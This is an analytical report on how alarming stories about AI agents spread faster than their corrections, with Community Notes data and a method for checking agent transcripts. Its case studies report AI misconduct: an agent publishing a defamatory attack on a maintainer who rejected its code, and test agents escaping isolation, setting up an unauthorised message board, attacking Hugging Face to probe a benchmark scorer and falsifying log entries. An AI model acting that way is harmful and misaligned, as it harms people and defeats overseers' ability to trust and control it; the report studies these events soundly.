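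An advantage of that size compounds with each round of sharing. Suppose, as an invented example, that each share of a true claim leads to 0.5 further shares on average. One tweet then grows to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2 shares, counting the original. If each share of a false claim leads to 70% more, or 0.85 further shares, the total is about 6.7.

To test whether novelty explained this, Vosoughi and his co-authors compared the topics of the rumours that about 5,000 users retweeted with the topics of tweets those users had been shown in the previous 60 days. The false rumours differed more from those tweets than the true ones did. Replies to the false rumours also expressed more surprise and disgust. The abstract adds fear, but the main text gives no separate figure for it, so the study is better evidence that novelty attracts people than that threat does. Editors seem sure that threat attracts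 readers. *Alarm Grows as Social Network Entirely for AI Starts Plotting Against Humans*, by Landymore, introduced Moltbook to the readers of Futurism.

Vosoughi and colleagues compared false news with true news, not original posts with their corrections, so their study doesn't show how far a correction lags behind the claim it corrects. A correction probably scores lower on their measure of novelty than the average true story, since anyone who saw the claim has already seen the topic. Their results also describe single cascades. A larger share of true rumours than of false ones set off more than 1,000 cascades, so a true story can still reach a large audience if thousands of people post it independently.

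Fact-checkers choose what to check, which could have skewed the sample. The team therefore had three students judge 13,240 more cascades that no fact-checking organisation had checked, and found nearly the same pattern. Removing automated accounts did not change the conclusions either.

Ranking could widen the gap in reach between an alarming post and its correction. X has a chronological feed and one ordered by an algorithm. If such an algorithm favours posts that draw responses, a reply calling a screenshot fake could raise the screenshot's ranking. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that fits this. When a Community Note appeared more than 47 hours after a post, the post went on to gain 13.6% more views and 27% more replies than it was estimated to gain without the note. But these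 counts mix both feeds, so curiosity about a noted post could explain the rise even if ranking had no effect.

The evidence about money is weaker. According to Field, Karpathy complained that Moltbook's fame had brought fake posts made to earn a share of advertising revenue, but this was his impression, not a count. The two messaging-app marketers Stewart traced had a different commercial reason to welcome the attention.

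### Karpathy, Musk and the Moltbook screenshots

Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had helped make the site famous. By 30 January 2026 he had written on X that what was going on there was "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. Takeoff means a sudden, self-reinforcing rise in AI abilities. His post quoted screenshots in which an agent asked for private spaces where humans could not read along.

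Platformer reported that the screenshots were fake. *MIT Technology Review* reported that a human pretending to be a bot had written the post, according to Business Today's *Moltbook hype unravels* (2026). "Fake" could mean an invented image or a real post under a false identity, and only the second fits *MIT Technology Review*'s account. Either way, the screenshot was not evidence of an agent that wanted privacy.

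Late that Friday Karpathy posted again, at greater length. He was not sure that the site was turning into a coordinated "skynet", the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, but he was sure it was "a complete mess of a computer security nightmare at scale" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*). In another passage, apparently from the same post, he called the whole thing "a dumpster fire" and advised people not to run such agents on their own computers (quoted in Roytburg, 2026, *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*). He wrote that he had tried the system only on an isolated machine and had been scared even then.

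Karpathy had partly retreated. He no longer sounded enchanted, but he still thought a network of agents on this scale was unprecedented, and he conceded that it looked like "the toddler version" of the early stages of many science-fiction stories about AI takeoff.

On Saturday 31 January, Musk replied, "Just the very early stages of the singularity." The singularity is the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and control. He had also answered "Yeah" to an investor who declared on Friday that it had already arrived. According to the Daily Dot, Musk was quoting Karpathy's long post on Saturday, so the most alarming endorsement of the weekend came after Karpathy had qualified his claims. Anyone who found the story through Musk had those qualifications directly below his comment, but in a much longer text.

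Stewart's thread about the three most viral screenshots appeared at about the same time. 9to5Mac pointed its readers to a Community Note that cast doubt on the story, but it is unclear when the note went up. On Monday 2 February, Fortune published Ma's article about Musk's warning at 10:52 in the morning. Less than three hours later it published Roytburg's, which called Moltbook "mostly just a hall of mirrors". By Friday, Fortune had reported that Karpathy had backtracked.

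These accounts include no dated view counts for Karpathy's posts, Musk's reply, Stewart's thread or the note, so the gap in reach between the alarm and its correction is unmeasured in this case. Musk's reply very probably reached far more people than Stewart's thread.

### How long a correction takes

X publishes its Community Notes data, so researchers can measure there what they cannot measure in the Karpathy case.

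A member of X's Community Notes programme writes a note on a post that seems misleading, and other members rate it. X shows the note to the public only if it has at least five ratings and members who have usually disagreed about earlier notes agree that it is helpful. X infers these differences in outlook from past ratings and doesn't ask members about their politics. This "bridging" rule makes it hard for one faction to push a note through, but it also delays publication.

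Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, studied 237,677 English-language posts from October 2022 to June 2024 for which somebody had written a Community Note. When X displayed a note, it appeared a median of 18.1 hours after the post. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, found a median of 15.3 hours for notes from January 2023 to May 2025. The average was 65.7 hours because a minority of notes came days late. Notes that end up rated helpful reach that status a median of 6.2 hours after they are written, so much of the delay comes before anyone has written the note.

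A simple formula turns a delay into a share of the audience. Let h be the half-life of a post's views, the time it takes to gain half of all the views it will ever get. If the flow of new views falls off steadily, the number still to come halves every h hours, and after t hours a fraction 2^(−t/h) remains. The share that the post has already gained is:

1 − 2^(−t/h)

If a post's views have a half-life of six hours and a correction arrives after 24, four half-lives have passed and the post has already had 94% of its views. The share is a little lower with measured delays. Chuai et al. found that posts with displayed notes took an average of 6.25 hours to collect half of the reposts they received in their first 36 hours, and the table uses that figure in every row except the first.

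| Correction arrives after | Half-life | Share gained before it | Basis for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 6 hours | 94% | Illustration |
| 18.1 hours | 6.25 hours | 87% | Median, Chuai and colleagues |
| 15.3 hours | 6.25 hours | 82% | Median, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues |
| 1.24 hours | 6.25 hours | 13% | Earliest note, Chuai and colleagues |

A post reaches a quarter of its audience in about two and a half hours, but only 5.2% of the displayed notes in the same data appeared within four hours.

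The formula overestimates how much of a post's spread happens before its correction. Slaughter and colleagues followed 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023, of which 6,757 received a publicly visible note. Without the notes, they estimate, those posts would have averaged 2.89 million views by 48 hours after the note appeared. The note prevented an average of 159,592 views, which was 13.5% of the roughly 1.18 million still to come when it appeared. The other 1.71 million, or 59%, had already happened. The same calculation for reposts gives 75%. With the half-life above and the study's median delay of about 23 hours, the formula would have predicted 92%.

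The difference has several causes. Some notes appear early, when many people have yet to see the post. An average over all posts includes these early notes, but a formula that uses one typical delay does not. The half-life counts only reposts in the first 36 hours, and popular posts circulate for longer than that. People also keep reading posts after reposting has mostly stopped, so views have a longer half-life than reposts.

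These figures also roughly compare the reach of an alarming post with that of its correction. On average, each noted post got about 1.7 million views without its note and about 1.0 million with it. A few enormous posts probably dominate these averages, and people who saw a post with its note may not have read the note.

The formula also assumes a single wave of attention, but Musk's reply to Karpathy brought a new audience a day after the first. If two equal waves start 24 hours apart and the correction comes 30 hours after the first begins, it misses 97% of the first wave but only half of the second, or 73% of the total. A slow correction therefore reaches a larger share of the audience when a story draws a second wave of attention.

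Notes may have become faster. The median delay was about 23 hours in data from 2023, 18.1 hours in data up to mid-2024 and 15.3 hours in data up to May 2025. This is only weak evidence, because the samples overlap and the teams chose posts differently. Slaughter and his co-authors mention that once X has displayed a note on a post with a particular image, it can now attach the note automatically to other posts with the same image. This could cut the delay for a reused screenshot to almost nothing.

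### Audience, wording and pictures

Even a quick correction may reach the wrong people. People who follow Musk may not follow Stewart, and those who read fact-checking sites are probably already inclined to doubt. Chuai and his co-authors cite a 2017 survey in which more than half of American adults had never visited such a site. Community Notes solve part of this problem because the note stays attached to the post when it is shared, but the note is lost when someone posts a screenshot on another platform.

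How a post reaches someone also seems to matter. Slaughter and his co-authors reconstructed the chains of reposts and found that notes shortened them more than the fall in reposts alone would explain. Notes therefore seem to have less influence on an author's followers than on strangers who see the post after several reposts. The researchers suggest that followers may share the author's beliefs, or feel more loyalty towards somebody they know.

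A correction is often harder to state than the claim. "Agents are asking for private channels" fits in a headline, but Stewart's finding has to explain that two posts led to marketers and another didn't exist. Careful reporters write sentences such as Ma's, that some of the most sensational posts "may be written by people or by bots prompted by people", which appeared several paragraphs below Musk's comment about the singularity. Simpler corrections seem to work better. Notes written at the reading level of a ten-year-old or below cut later reposts by 47.4%, against 38.8% for notes above the level of a fifteen- or sixteen-year-old. Slaughter and his co-authors warn that this is only an association, since the simpler notes may be correcting simpler errors.

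A fabricated post is also more striking than its correction, because the forger has an image with a robot's name and a sinister sentence, while the debunker has at best an empty search result. Repeating the image to explain what is wrong with it spreads it further.

However, notes cut later reposts by 50.7% for posts with a single image, compared with 37.9% for text-only posts. Chuai et al. found a similar difference. The effect was also among the strongest when the note's writer objected to altered media or misleading satire. A note, if one is added, should therefore work especially well on a doctored Moltbook screenshot.

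### How often notes appear, and what they change

Most notes never appear. X displayed 10.1% of the notes in the data of Chuai and colleagues. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues analysed about 1.8 million notes and found that raters had agreed on whether a note was helpful or unhelpful in 11.5% of cases, leaving the rest undecided. Their table shows a published note on 10.5% of the posts for which anybody had written one. That share was higher, at 16.9%, among the posts that Slaughter and colleagues followed.

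These percentages cover only posts on which somebody wrote a note, so they don't measure the share of misleading posts that X corrects. Nobody knows how many misleading posts never get a note. Some alarming posts also contain nothing to check. Musk's remark about the singularity was an opinion about the future, so a note could at most have objected to the post underneath it.

Once a note appears, it clearly reduces sharing, and three teams have estimated by how much. Chuai and his co-authors paired each noted post with a similar one that had no visible note, and compared how reposting changed in the two groups. Slaughter and his co-authors built a comparison for each noted post by blending posts whose proposed notes had never appeared, so that the mixture matched the noted post's history of views, likes, replies and reposts. The third estimate comes from *Collaboratively adding context to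 social media posts* (2024).

| Study | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall in all reposts |
|---|---|---|
| Chuai and colleagues | 62.0% | 15.3% |
| Slaughter and colleagues | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* | Almost half | 16% to 21% |

The results agree despite the different methods, which is reassuring. The breakdown by Slaughter and his co-authors shows that the delay makes the figures in the second column much lower than those in the first.

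| Note appeared after | Fall in later reposts | Fall in all reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Chuai and colleagues also simulated what would have happened if every note had appeared two hours after the post. Total reposts would have fallen by 53.1%. The reduction was smaller with longer simulated delays, and after 24 hours it was no longer statistically significant.

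Notes also make authors more likely to delete their posts, an effect these figures mostly miss. Chuai and his co-authors compared posts whose notes had scored just above the threshold for display with posts whose notes had scored just below it. The two groups should be much alike apart from the visible note, and the odds of deletion were roughly twice as high when the note was displayed. Deletion stops the spread on X, but it also removes the original that a sceptic would need to check a surviving screenshot.

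Other findings are less favourable. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites a separate analysis by Chuai's team that found no effect of notes on engagement with misinformation. This may contradict the favourable findings less than it seems to, because a measure that halves sharing but arrives late and on one post in ten could easily have no visible effect on misinformation as a whole. The same review cites research in which accounts gained followers, likes and engagement after one of their posts received a note. According to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), notes also prompt more angry and disgusted replies.

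Notes cut later reposts by 55.8% for accounts with many followers and by 69.2% for accounts with few. A note on a post by someone like Karpathy or Musk would probably have reduced reposts, though by less than the same note on a post from an account with few followers.

### Belief after the correction

Views and reposts are easy to count, but any harm lies in what people go on believing, and the evidence on that is weaker. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* describes experiments in which people who saw notes beside misleading posts were better at spotting which posts were misleading, and trusted a note with an explanation more than a bare warning label. This held regardless of their politics. X has reported that its users are less likely to agree with a misleading post when they see a note.

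Those results show what people think while they can see the note. Slaughter and his co-authors warn that the effect may not last, citing research in which seeing a false claim made people more likely to agree with it later, even if they first doubted it. They therefore consider every view that a note prevents meaningful, and caution against assuming that the fall in likes and reposts cancels the effect of seeing the claim. They add that people who stop reposting a claim may only have become reluctant to support it in public.

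The field studies do not track anyone's beliefs over weeks or months, so they do not show how long people keep believing a story after it is corrected. But posts claiming that Facebook had shut down its chatbots in a panic were still circulating four years after one of the researchers had explained what happened.

### Quick doubt about Moltbook

The Moltbook case suggests that alarm doesn't always spread faster than doubt. The general public noticed the site on 30 January. By 2 February, Platformer had reported that many of the most popular posts about it on X were fake, and Fortune had published Roytburg's article with Wiz's count of 17,000 human owners. By 8 February, *MIT Technology Review* had called the site "AI theater".

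Three days is twelve half-lives for a post on X, but news readers are a different audience, and many of them had never seen Karpathy's post. Somebody who first heard of Moltbook from Roytburg read the doubts first, and then read about the alarm as something that admirers had believed over the weekend.

Roytburg's article also had an advantage over most corrections because it was itself alarming. Its headline warned of a "disaster waiting to happen", and it reported that outsiders could have planted instructions for other people's agents in live posts. It replaced a story about plotting machines with one about stolen passwords. If novelty and threat help an original post to spread, they should also help a correction that contains a new threat. Platformer's column had a more accurate message that was harder to pass on. It presented doubt as one of several ways to see the site and argued that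 much of Moltbook really was the work of bots.

### Corrections that went wrong

Shortening a correction can remove its qualifications, just as shortening a news story can remove the conditions of an experiment. *MIT Technology Review* wrote that people posing as bots had posted "a lot of the viral comments". Its next sentence was about "the bot-written posts", and described even those as the result of people directing the bots. The magazine plainly thought that both kinds existed, but *Business Today* ran the headline "Viral posts were human-written, not AI". The article quoted Gaurav Sen, the head of InterviewReady, who extended the claim to the whole site when he told his followers on X that the magazine "has confirmed that posts on Moltbook were fake".

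Sen also shortened Karpathy's "The most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently" to "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff", which turned a comparison to a takeoff into a claim that one was happening. NDTV repeated the shorter version, attributed it to many AI influencers, and described Moltbook as mostly human posts. The article also got the year of the launch wrong.

Sen then told people who worry about AI taking over within a few years not to, because there was "no research basis" for that opinion. The fakes don't support that conclusion. Fabricated posts on a forum are a reason to ignore those posts, but they have no bearing on laboratory tests or on arguments that never mentioned Moltbook.

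The claim that everything on the site was fake was also wrong on the evidence available that week. Stewart himself told reporters that the content was probably a mixture of human writing, AI writing and AI writing on subjects that people had chosen, according to Fortune. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that comments were arriving too fast for people to have dictated them all. Scripts could still have produced them, but Platformer noted that Claude, the model behind many of the agents, has a documented tendency to drift into talk about consciousness when it converses with copies of itself, so much of what looked suspicious on Moltbook is what those models tend to write to each other.

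Roytburg's article overstates the evidence more subtly. It reports that the "vast majority" of the agents "were not autonomous at all", and gives Wiz's figure of 17,000 owners as the reason, but a count of owners can't show who wrote the posts. Readers who had believed that 1.5 million agents were thinking for themselves could now believe that 17,000 people were controlling them, which the database did not show either.

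A correction can also be false. In October 2025 the television channel MSNBC posted a clip on X of large crowds at a protest in Boston. A proposed Community Note claimed that the video dated from 2017. According to *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, the note was a draft that only some users could see, and X's system never approved it. Screenshots of it spread anyway, Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them that he later deleted, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. The BBC and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, confirmed that the video was new.

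An AI wrote the note. X had opened the programme to automated writers that September, and eight such accounts were soon producing between 5% and 10% of the notes the public saw each day. Other drafts by these bots wrongly treated Donald Trump as a private citizen in the autumn of 2025, and human raters rejected them. The raters did not approve the Boston note either, so the safeguard worked as X intended. The screenshot bypassed it because a picture of a rejected draft looks much like a picture of a note that people of differing views have endorsed.

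Sofia Rubinson, a senior editor at NewsGuard, told CJR that she could not remember another case of a false claim spreading from a screenshot of a note that people were still rating. The bot, Zesty Walnut Grackle, eventually wrote a correction and attached a screenshot of its own wrong note.

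## Checking a single reported transcript

A correction may come late, be wrong, or never come, so anyone who needs to know whether a story about an agent is true may have to check it themselves. Most of the checking can be done in eight steps.

| Step | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Find the first post | Did the output exist? |
| 2. Look for the original on the platform and in web archives | Did the output exist? |
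| 3. Identify the operator and any interest they have in the story | Who or what caused it? |
| 4. Obtain the instructions and configuration files | Who or what caused it? |
| 5. Read the whole log | Who or what caused it? Did it have an effect beyond words? |
| 6. Ask how many runs there were | How often does it happen? |
| 7. Rerun the agent with the same settings | How often does it happen? Who or what caused it? |
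| 8. Look for effects outside the text | Did it have an effect beyond words? |

Anyone can search for the original post, but usually only the operator can provide the settings, the log and the number of runs. The order of these checks is only a guide. If a story says that an agent deleted a company's database, for example, asking the company is the quickest check.

### Looking for the original

By the time a screenshot reaches a reader, several people may have copied it. *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (Zaki, Nelson and Weigle, 2026) describes a Facebook account that shared a screenshot of an Instagram post, which itself contained a screenshot of a tweet. Anyone in such a chain can crop the image or drop the caption. The first post matters because its author may have said plainly that it was a joke. During Microsoft's global outage in July 2024, a fake Southwest Airlines tweet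 went viral. People who knew the airline used old computers could tell it was satire, but others might have taken it for a real announcement.

Posting a screenshot isn't suspicious in itself. People do it to carry a post to another platform, or to keep a copy in case the author deletes the original.

*Categorizing Social Media Screenshots for Identifying Author Misattribution* (2024) suggests looking for the original with a search engine, on fact-checking sites and in web archives. A web archive, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, keeps dated copies of web pages, including some that have since disappeared. The copies are filed by web address, which a screenshot of a post rarely shows. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, recommends checking archived copies of the account's timeline for the post.

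*Reverse TweetedAt* (2026) uses the time in a screenshot to look for archived copies of an X post. The number in a post's address encodes when the post was created, so a time correct to the minute fixes roughly the first seven of the nineteen digits. The checker can then search for archived addresses that start with those digits. The search may take several tries because X displays times in the viewer's time zone. Zaki, Nelson and Weigle (2025), in *Web Archives for Verifying Attribution in Twitter Screenshots*, tested a related method on 1,571 screenshots of single tweets. Their method extracts the account name, time and wording from the image and uses them to find candidate copies in the Wayback Machine.

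An archived copy is good evidence that the account published the words, even if the post is no longer online. A failed search is harder to interpret, because archives save well-known accounts far more often than obscure ones. Suppose an archive holds 90% of a celebrity's posts and 2% of an unknown bot's, and the checker starts out thinking a screenshot is equally likely to be real or fake. Finding nothing raises the chance of a fake to 91% for the celebrity but leaves it at about 50% for the bot, and most agents on Moltbook are closer to the bot.

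Archived copies can be doubted too. *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (2019) describes a dispute over old blog posts by the television host Joy-Ann Reid, in which the Internet Archive had to deny that its copies had been hacked. The paper proposes storing a fingerprint of each archived page in several other archives, so that later changes can be detected. *The Use of Web Archives in Disinformation Research* (2023) notes that copies in several independent archives are much harder to manipulate than a screenshot. A reader who finds a strange post can help by saving the page to an archive immediately. For a Moltbook post from before 1 February, when outsiders could rewrite the database, even a perfect archived copy shows only what the site displayed.

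### The whistleblower's badge

If the original exists, the next step is to find out who is behind it. A January 2026 hoax that didn't involve agents shows what a checker can learn by dealing with the source directly.

An anonymous Reddit user who claimed to be a software engineer wrote that an unnamed food delivery app gave its drivers a "desperation score" and kept well-paid orders from those who scored high. The post got 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X got more than 36 million views. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes how Casey Newton, the publication's founder, contacted the author and asked for proof of identity. The author sent him a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge and, the next day, an 18-page internal report full of charts and formulas.

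The report fooled Newton at first. He became suspicious when the source pressed him about when he would publish and could not name a colleague who might explain the document. Newton then uploaded the badge to Gemini, Google's AI model, which can detect SynthID, a watermark Google embeds in images its AI produces. According to Gemini's output, Google AI had edited or generated most or all of the image. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the source said goodbye and later deleted his account.

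The software looks for a signal that Google put there on purpose, unlike a chatbot asked whether a picture looks artificial, a method Newton calls notoriously unreliable. The result is strong evidence when the watermark is present and almost none when it is absent, since a forger could have used another company's model or an ordinary photo editor. A source who used Google's tools only to blur the name on a real badge might also leave a watermark, although "most or all" suggests more than that.

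Newton had other evidence. The source made frequent spelling mistakes in messages but not in the original post. The report backed up every accusation in the post, including some with no obvious connection to the report's subject. A former engineer at a ridesharing company who read it said that companies describe their experiments in narrow documents and don't write down sinister plans. Uber Eats and DoorDash denied the accusations, and a DoorDash executive told Axios that the practices were "antithetical" to how the company works (*DoorDash responds to AI hoax*, 2026). The companies would have wanted to deny a true story too, so their denials are weaker evidence than the badge.

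Jones (2026) reports in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* that some news outlets had given the accusations credibility before journalists exposed the evidence as fake. Newton's explanation is that an 18-page technical report used to be credible partly because nobody would spend so long on a prank. A language model can now write one in minutes. It can also write a long, detailed agent log with timestamps and error messages, so the length of a log is no longer a reason to believe it.

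### What each form of evidence can settle

| Evidence | What it can settle | What may still be missing or false |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | That somebody made this image | Everything else, including whether the text ever existed |
| Public share link | That this conversation is on the company's server | Standing instructions, other attempts, events outside the chat |
| Full log with configuration | The instructions, the order of events, what the tools returned | Other runs; the operator may have edited or invented the log |
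| Log examined by an outsider | The same, with some assurance that the log is genuine and complete | Whatever the outsider could not see or failed to notice |

Chatbots such as ChatGPT let users publish a conversation as a page on the company's server, and people sometimes offer the link as proof that a transcript wasn't faked. The link is close to proof that the output existed, because a forger would have to break into the server, or set up a copy at a similar address and hope that nobody reads the address closely.

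The link is much weaker evidence of what caused the output. Suppose Marta puts her Victorian butler persona in her chatbot's general settings, which apply to every conversation. She asks "How is my inbox looking?" in twenty separate chats and shares the gloomiest. Visitors see a harmless question and a chilling answer. They can't see the other nineteen chats or, if the page doesn't display her settings, the butler persona, so the genuine link leaves the same false impression as her screenshot did.

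Agents like those on Moltbook often have no share link, because they run on their owners' computers. The nearest equivalent is a link to whatever the agent published. A checker should therefore ask the operator for the settings files as they were at the time, every message the operator sent, the tool calls with their results, and the model's name and version. It also helps to ask for any runs the operator chose not to post.

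With all that, someone else can rerun the agent. Marta's agent could tidy a copy of the same mailbox forty times with the butler file and forty times without it. If it complains about her correspondence in thirty runs with the file and in none without, the file is very probably the cause. Even with no complaints in forty runs, the true rate without the file could still be as high as about 7%, so the test is better evidence about the cause than about whether the agent would ever do this unprompted. Reruns become impossible once a company withdraws the model, and less exact once the agent has rewritten its own memory files.

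### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

The story that Ars Technica covered using invented quotations is a good example for these steps, because most of it turned out to be true. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small improvement to the code. Shambaugh rejected it because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent then published a 1,100-word blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping.

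Readers could confirm this incident without a screenshot. Willison (2026) gave the number of the proposal on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and reported that the agent had replied to the rejection with a link to its own post. The AI Incident Database's *SOUL.md* dates the incident to 11 February.

The harder question was who or what had caused it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of blog posts, Shambaugh asked readers for tools to analyse the account's activity, and one showed him how to extract it from GitHub. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and it published the attack eight hours in. This makes it very unlikely that a person was operating the account by hand. Shambaugh also took it as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. That goes a little too far,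 as with Li's timing test, because an operator could have sent one message during the seventh hour.

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh had asked anyone who claimed to run the agent to prove it by posting a code on one of its accounts. The operator published a statement on the agent's blog, which shows that the writer controlled the account but not that the statement is true.

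According to the statement, the agent was a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, with instructions to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and blog often about its work. The operator mostly sent messages of a few words, such as "respond how you want", and denied having ordered the attack or read it beforehand. The sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond" appears between those two denials. The operator probably meant "did not", given the denials on either side, but the sentence as written is an admission of the point in dispute.

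The operator also published the agent's persona file. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you", and "Don't be an asshole." Shambaugh found the file remarkable mainly for how tame it was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The agent had published a copy that matched except for some missing lines at the end, but this is weak confirmation because the operator could post on the agent's blog.

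Shambaugh gives his own odds for what happened:

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without direction | 75% |
| The operator ordered it, or saw it coming and approved | 20% |
| A person wrote it, or prompted a chatbot for it, and posed as an agent | 5% |

The 5% estimate is the best supported of the three. Long posts appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them, and their style is unlike the operator's, even in the shape of the apostrophes. Shambaugh cites, as evidence for an impostor, an estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. This appears to be Li's figure for accounts with irregular timing, so it barely supports the impostor explanation.

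There is much less evidence for the split between 75% and 20%. An agent ordered to "hit back at him" would have worked just as fast, in the same style and through the same blog. The evidence about the operator's role is the operator's own account, the absence of further attacks, the agent's later apology, and a comment in which the agent wrote that it received guidance to avoid arguments only after the incident. In that exchange the agent also claimed to have deployed itself, so Shambaugh advises against relying on it. The operator was anonymous, waited six days to come forward, and had reason to play down their involvement. A reader could reasonably judge the two explanations closer in probability than Shambaugh does.

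Even if nobody ordered the attack, a person may have written the line that led to it. Some lines of the persona file contain spelling mistakes that suggest a human author, while others read as if a model wrote them. OpenClaw's standard version of the file includes an invitation for the agent to update it. The operator claimed not to know when the line "Don't stand down" had appeared.

The full log could settle much of this, but it is probably gone. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports that the operator had switched between models from several companies. Nobody outside knows which of them wrote the post, so a convincing rerun isn't possible either.

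The public record still gives some evidence of how often such attacks happen. The agent went on proposing changes to other projects, and Shambaugh found no other attacks. He published the GitHub data, so someone could count how many times the agent was rejected and didn't retaliate. That would give a retaliation rate for one agent with one persona file, which is more than most viral stories provide.

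The code stayed out of matplotlib, and Shambaugh says it would have been rejected on technical grounds anyway. But his impression is that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where people had linked to the agent's post rather than to his account or the GitHub discussion. If he is right, many readers judged the dispute from one side's excerpt even though the full exchange was public.

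### What the logs settled about the Hugging Face attack

Shambaugh had to work from outside, but in August 2026 researchers had inside access to investigate a much larger incident. In July, some agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another.

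METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face separately reported the date it cut off the agents' access, which matches the transcripts.

The logs also changed the explanation for the attack. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had repeated OpenAI's account that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the benchmark, and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They believed the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, but OpenAI had never switched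 on such a check. No screenshot of the attack could have shown any of this. The agents' reasoning also showed that they knew the attack was outside their task, which matters for deciding whether they had merely misunderstood the task.

Even with full logs, the share of agents that took part in the attack depends on which agents are counted. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand joined in, compared with about 58% of all agents that used the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so if that means at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% of the total took part. A headline could accurately use any of these figures. The 90% figure is the best guide to what such agents do once they have found one another, while the share of all agents launched is the best guide to how often agents in a test of this size end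 up taking part.

At least 96 of the transcripts in the investigation, about 7%, contained entries that agents had falsified. In one, a command that should have printed a certain word is followed by a result with a different word. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer. The cases METR noticed were small tests, but it could not rule out that it had missed more skilful falsifications. Honest logs can also be misread. METR at first took the label PHASEONE for a stage in a joint project, and learned only on its third visit that it was part of an agent's name.

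Three people could not read all the material, so they relied heavily on AI models to analyse it, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a part in the incident. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes a footnote in which METR admits that one AI analyst described a plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first may have overstated the problem. METR found no sign that either did this on purpose.

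The investigation also had limits. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it set the period that the investigators could examine. The seven questions that METR and OpenAI agreed on did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR could not rerun the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. Still, the report had some independence, and one LessWrong commenter went too far in concluding that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". The investigators took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and they published findings that were embarrassing for OpenAI. They also wrote that no redaction had removed anything important to their conclusions, except where they said so. But they acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting decisions.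 Their account deserves more trust than OpenAI's word alone, but less than the account of an investigator who could demand the records.

### When a true report sounds like an old hoax

People fooled by a few fakes may start to dismiss everything that looks similar. After Ars Technica retracted its article, Shambaugh asked the site to state the exact reason, because some readers had already taken the retraction to mean the agent's attack never happened.

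Correction systems do little to prevent this, because most of them only flag false content. *Fact-check?* (2026) quotes X's documentation, under which a Community Note can appear on a post only if it calls the post potentially misleading. Members of the programme can write notes saying a post is accurate, but only other raters see them, so ordinary users can't tell a post that was checked and found accurate from one that nobody checked.

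In January, Moltbook screenshots of agents that wanted to talk without humans reading along turned out to be marketing or inventions. In July, during the Hugging Face attack, agents that were supposed to be isolated did set up a message board that nobody had authorised. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Posted as a screenshot without a source, that line would have looked just like the January fakes. Those fakes would have made the attack easy to dismiss, but they were a good reason to ask for the logs.

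They should also have lowered a reader's starting estimate, but good evidence can easily overcome that. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader believes only one in five dramatic stories about agents is true. A screenshot alone barely changes that estimate, since fakes come with screenshots too. Now suppose the story comes with a public record on a site that the agent's operator doesn't control, such as the GitHub discussion in Shambaugh's case. Also suppose that 90% of true stories of this kind have such a record but only 2% of false ones do. The reader's estimate should rise from 20% to about 92%. A reader who started at 5% should end up at about 70%.

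## Counting the transcripts that users post

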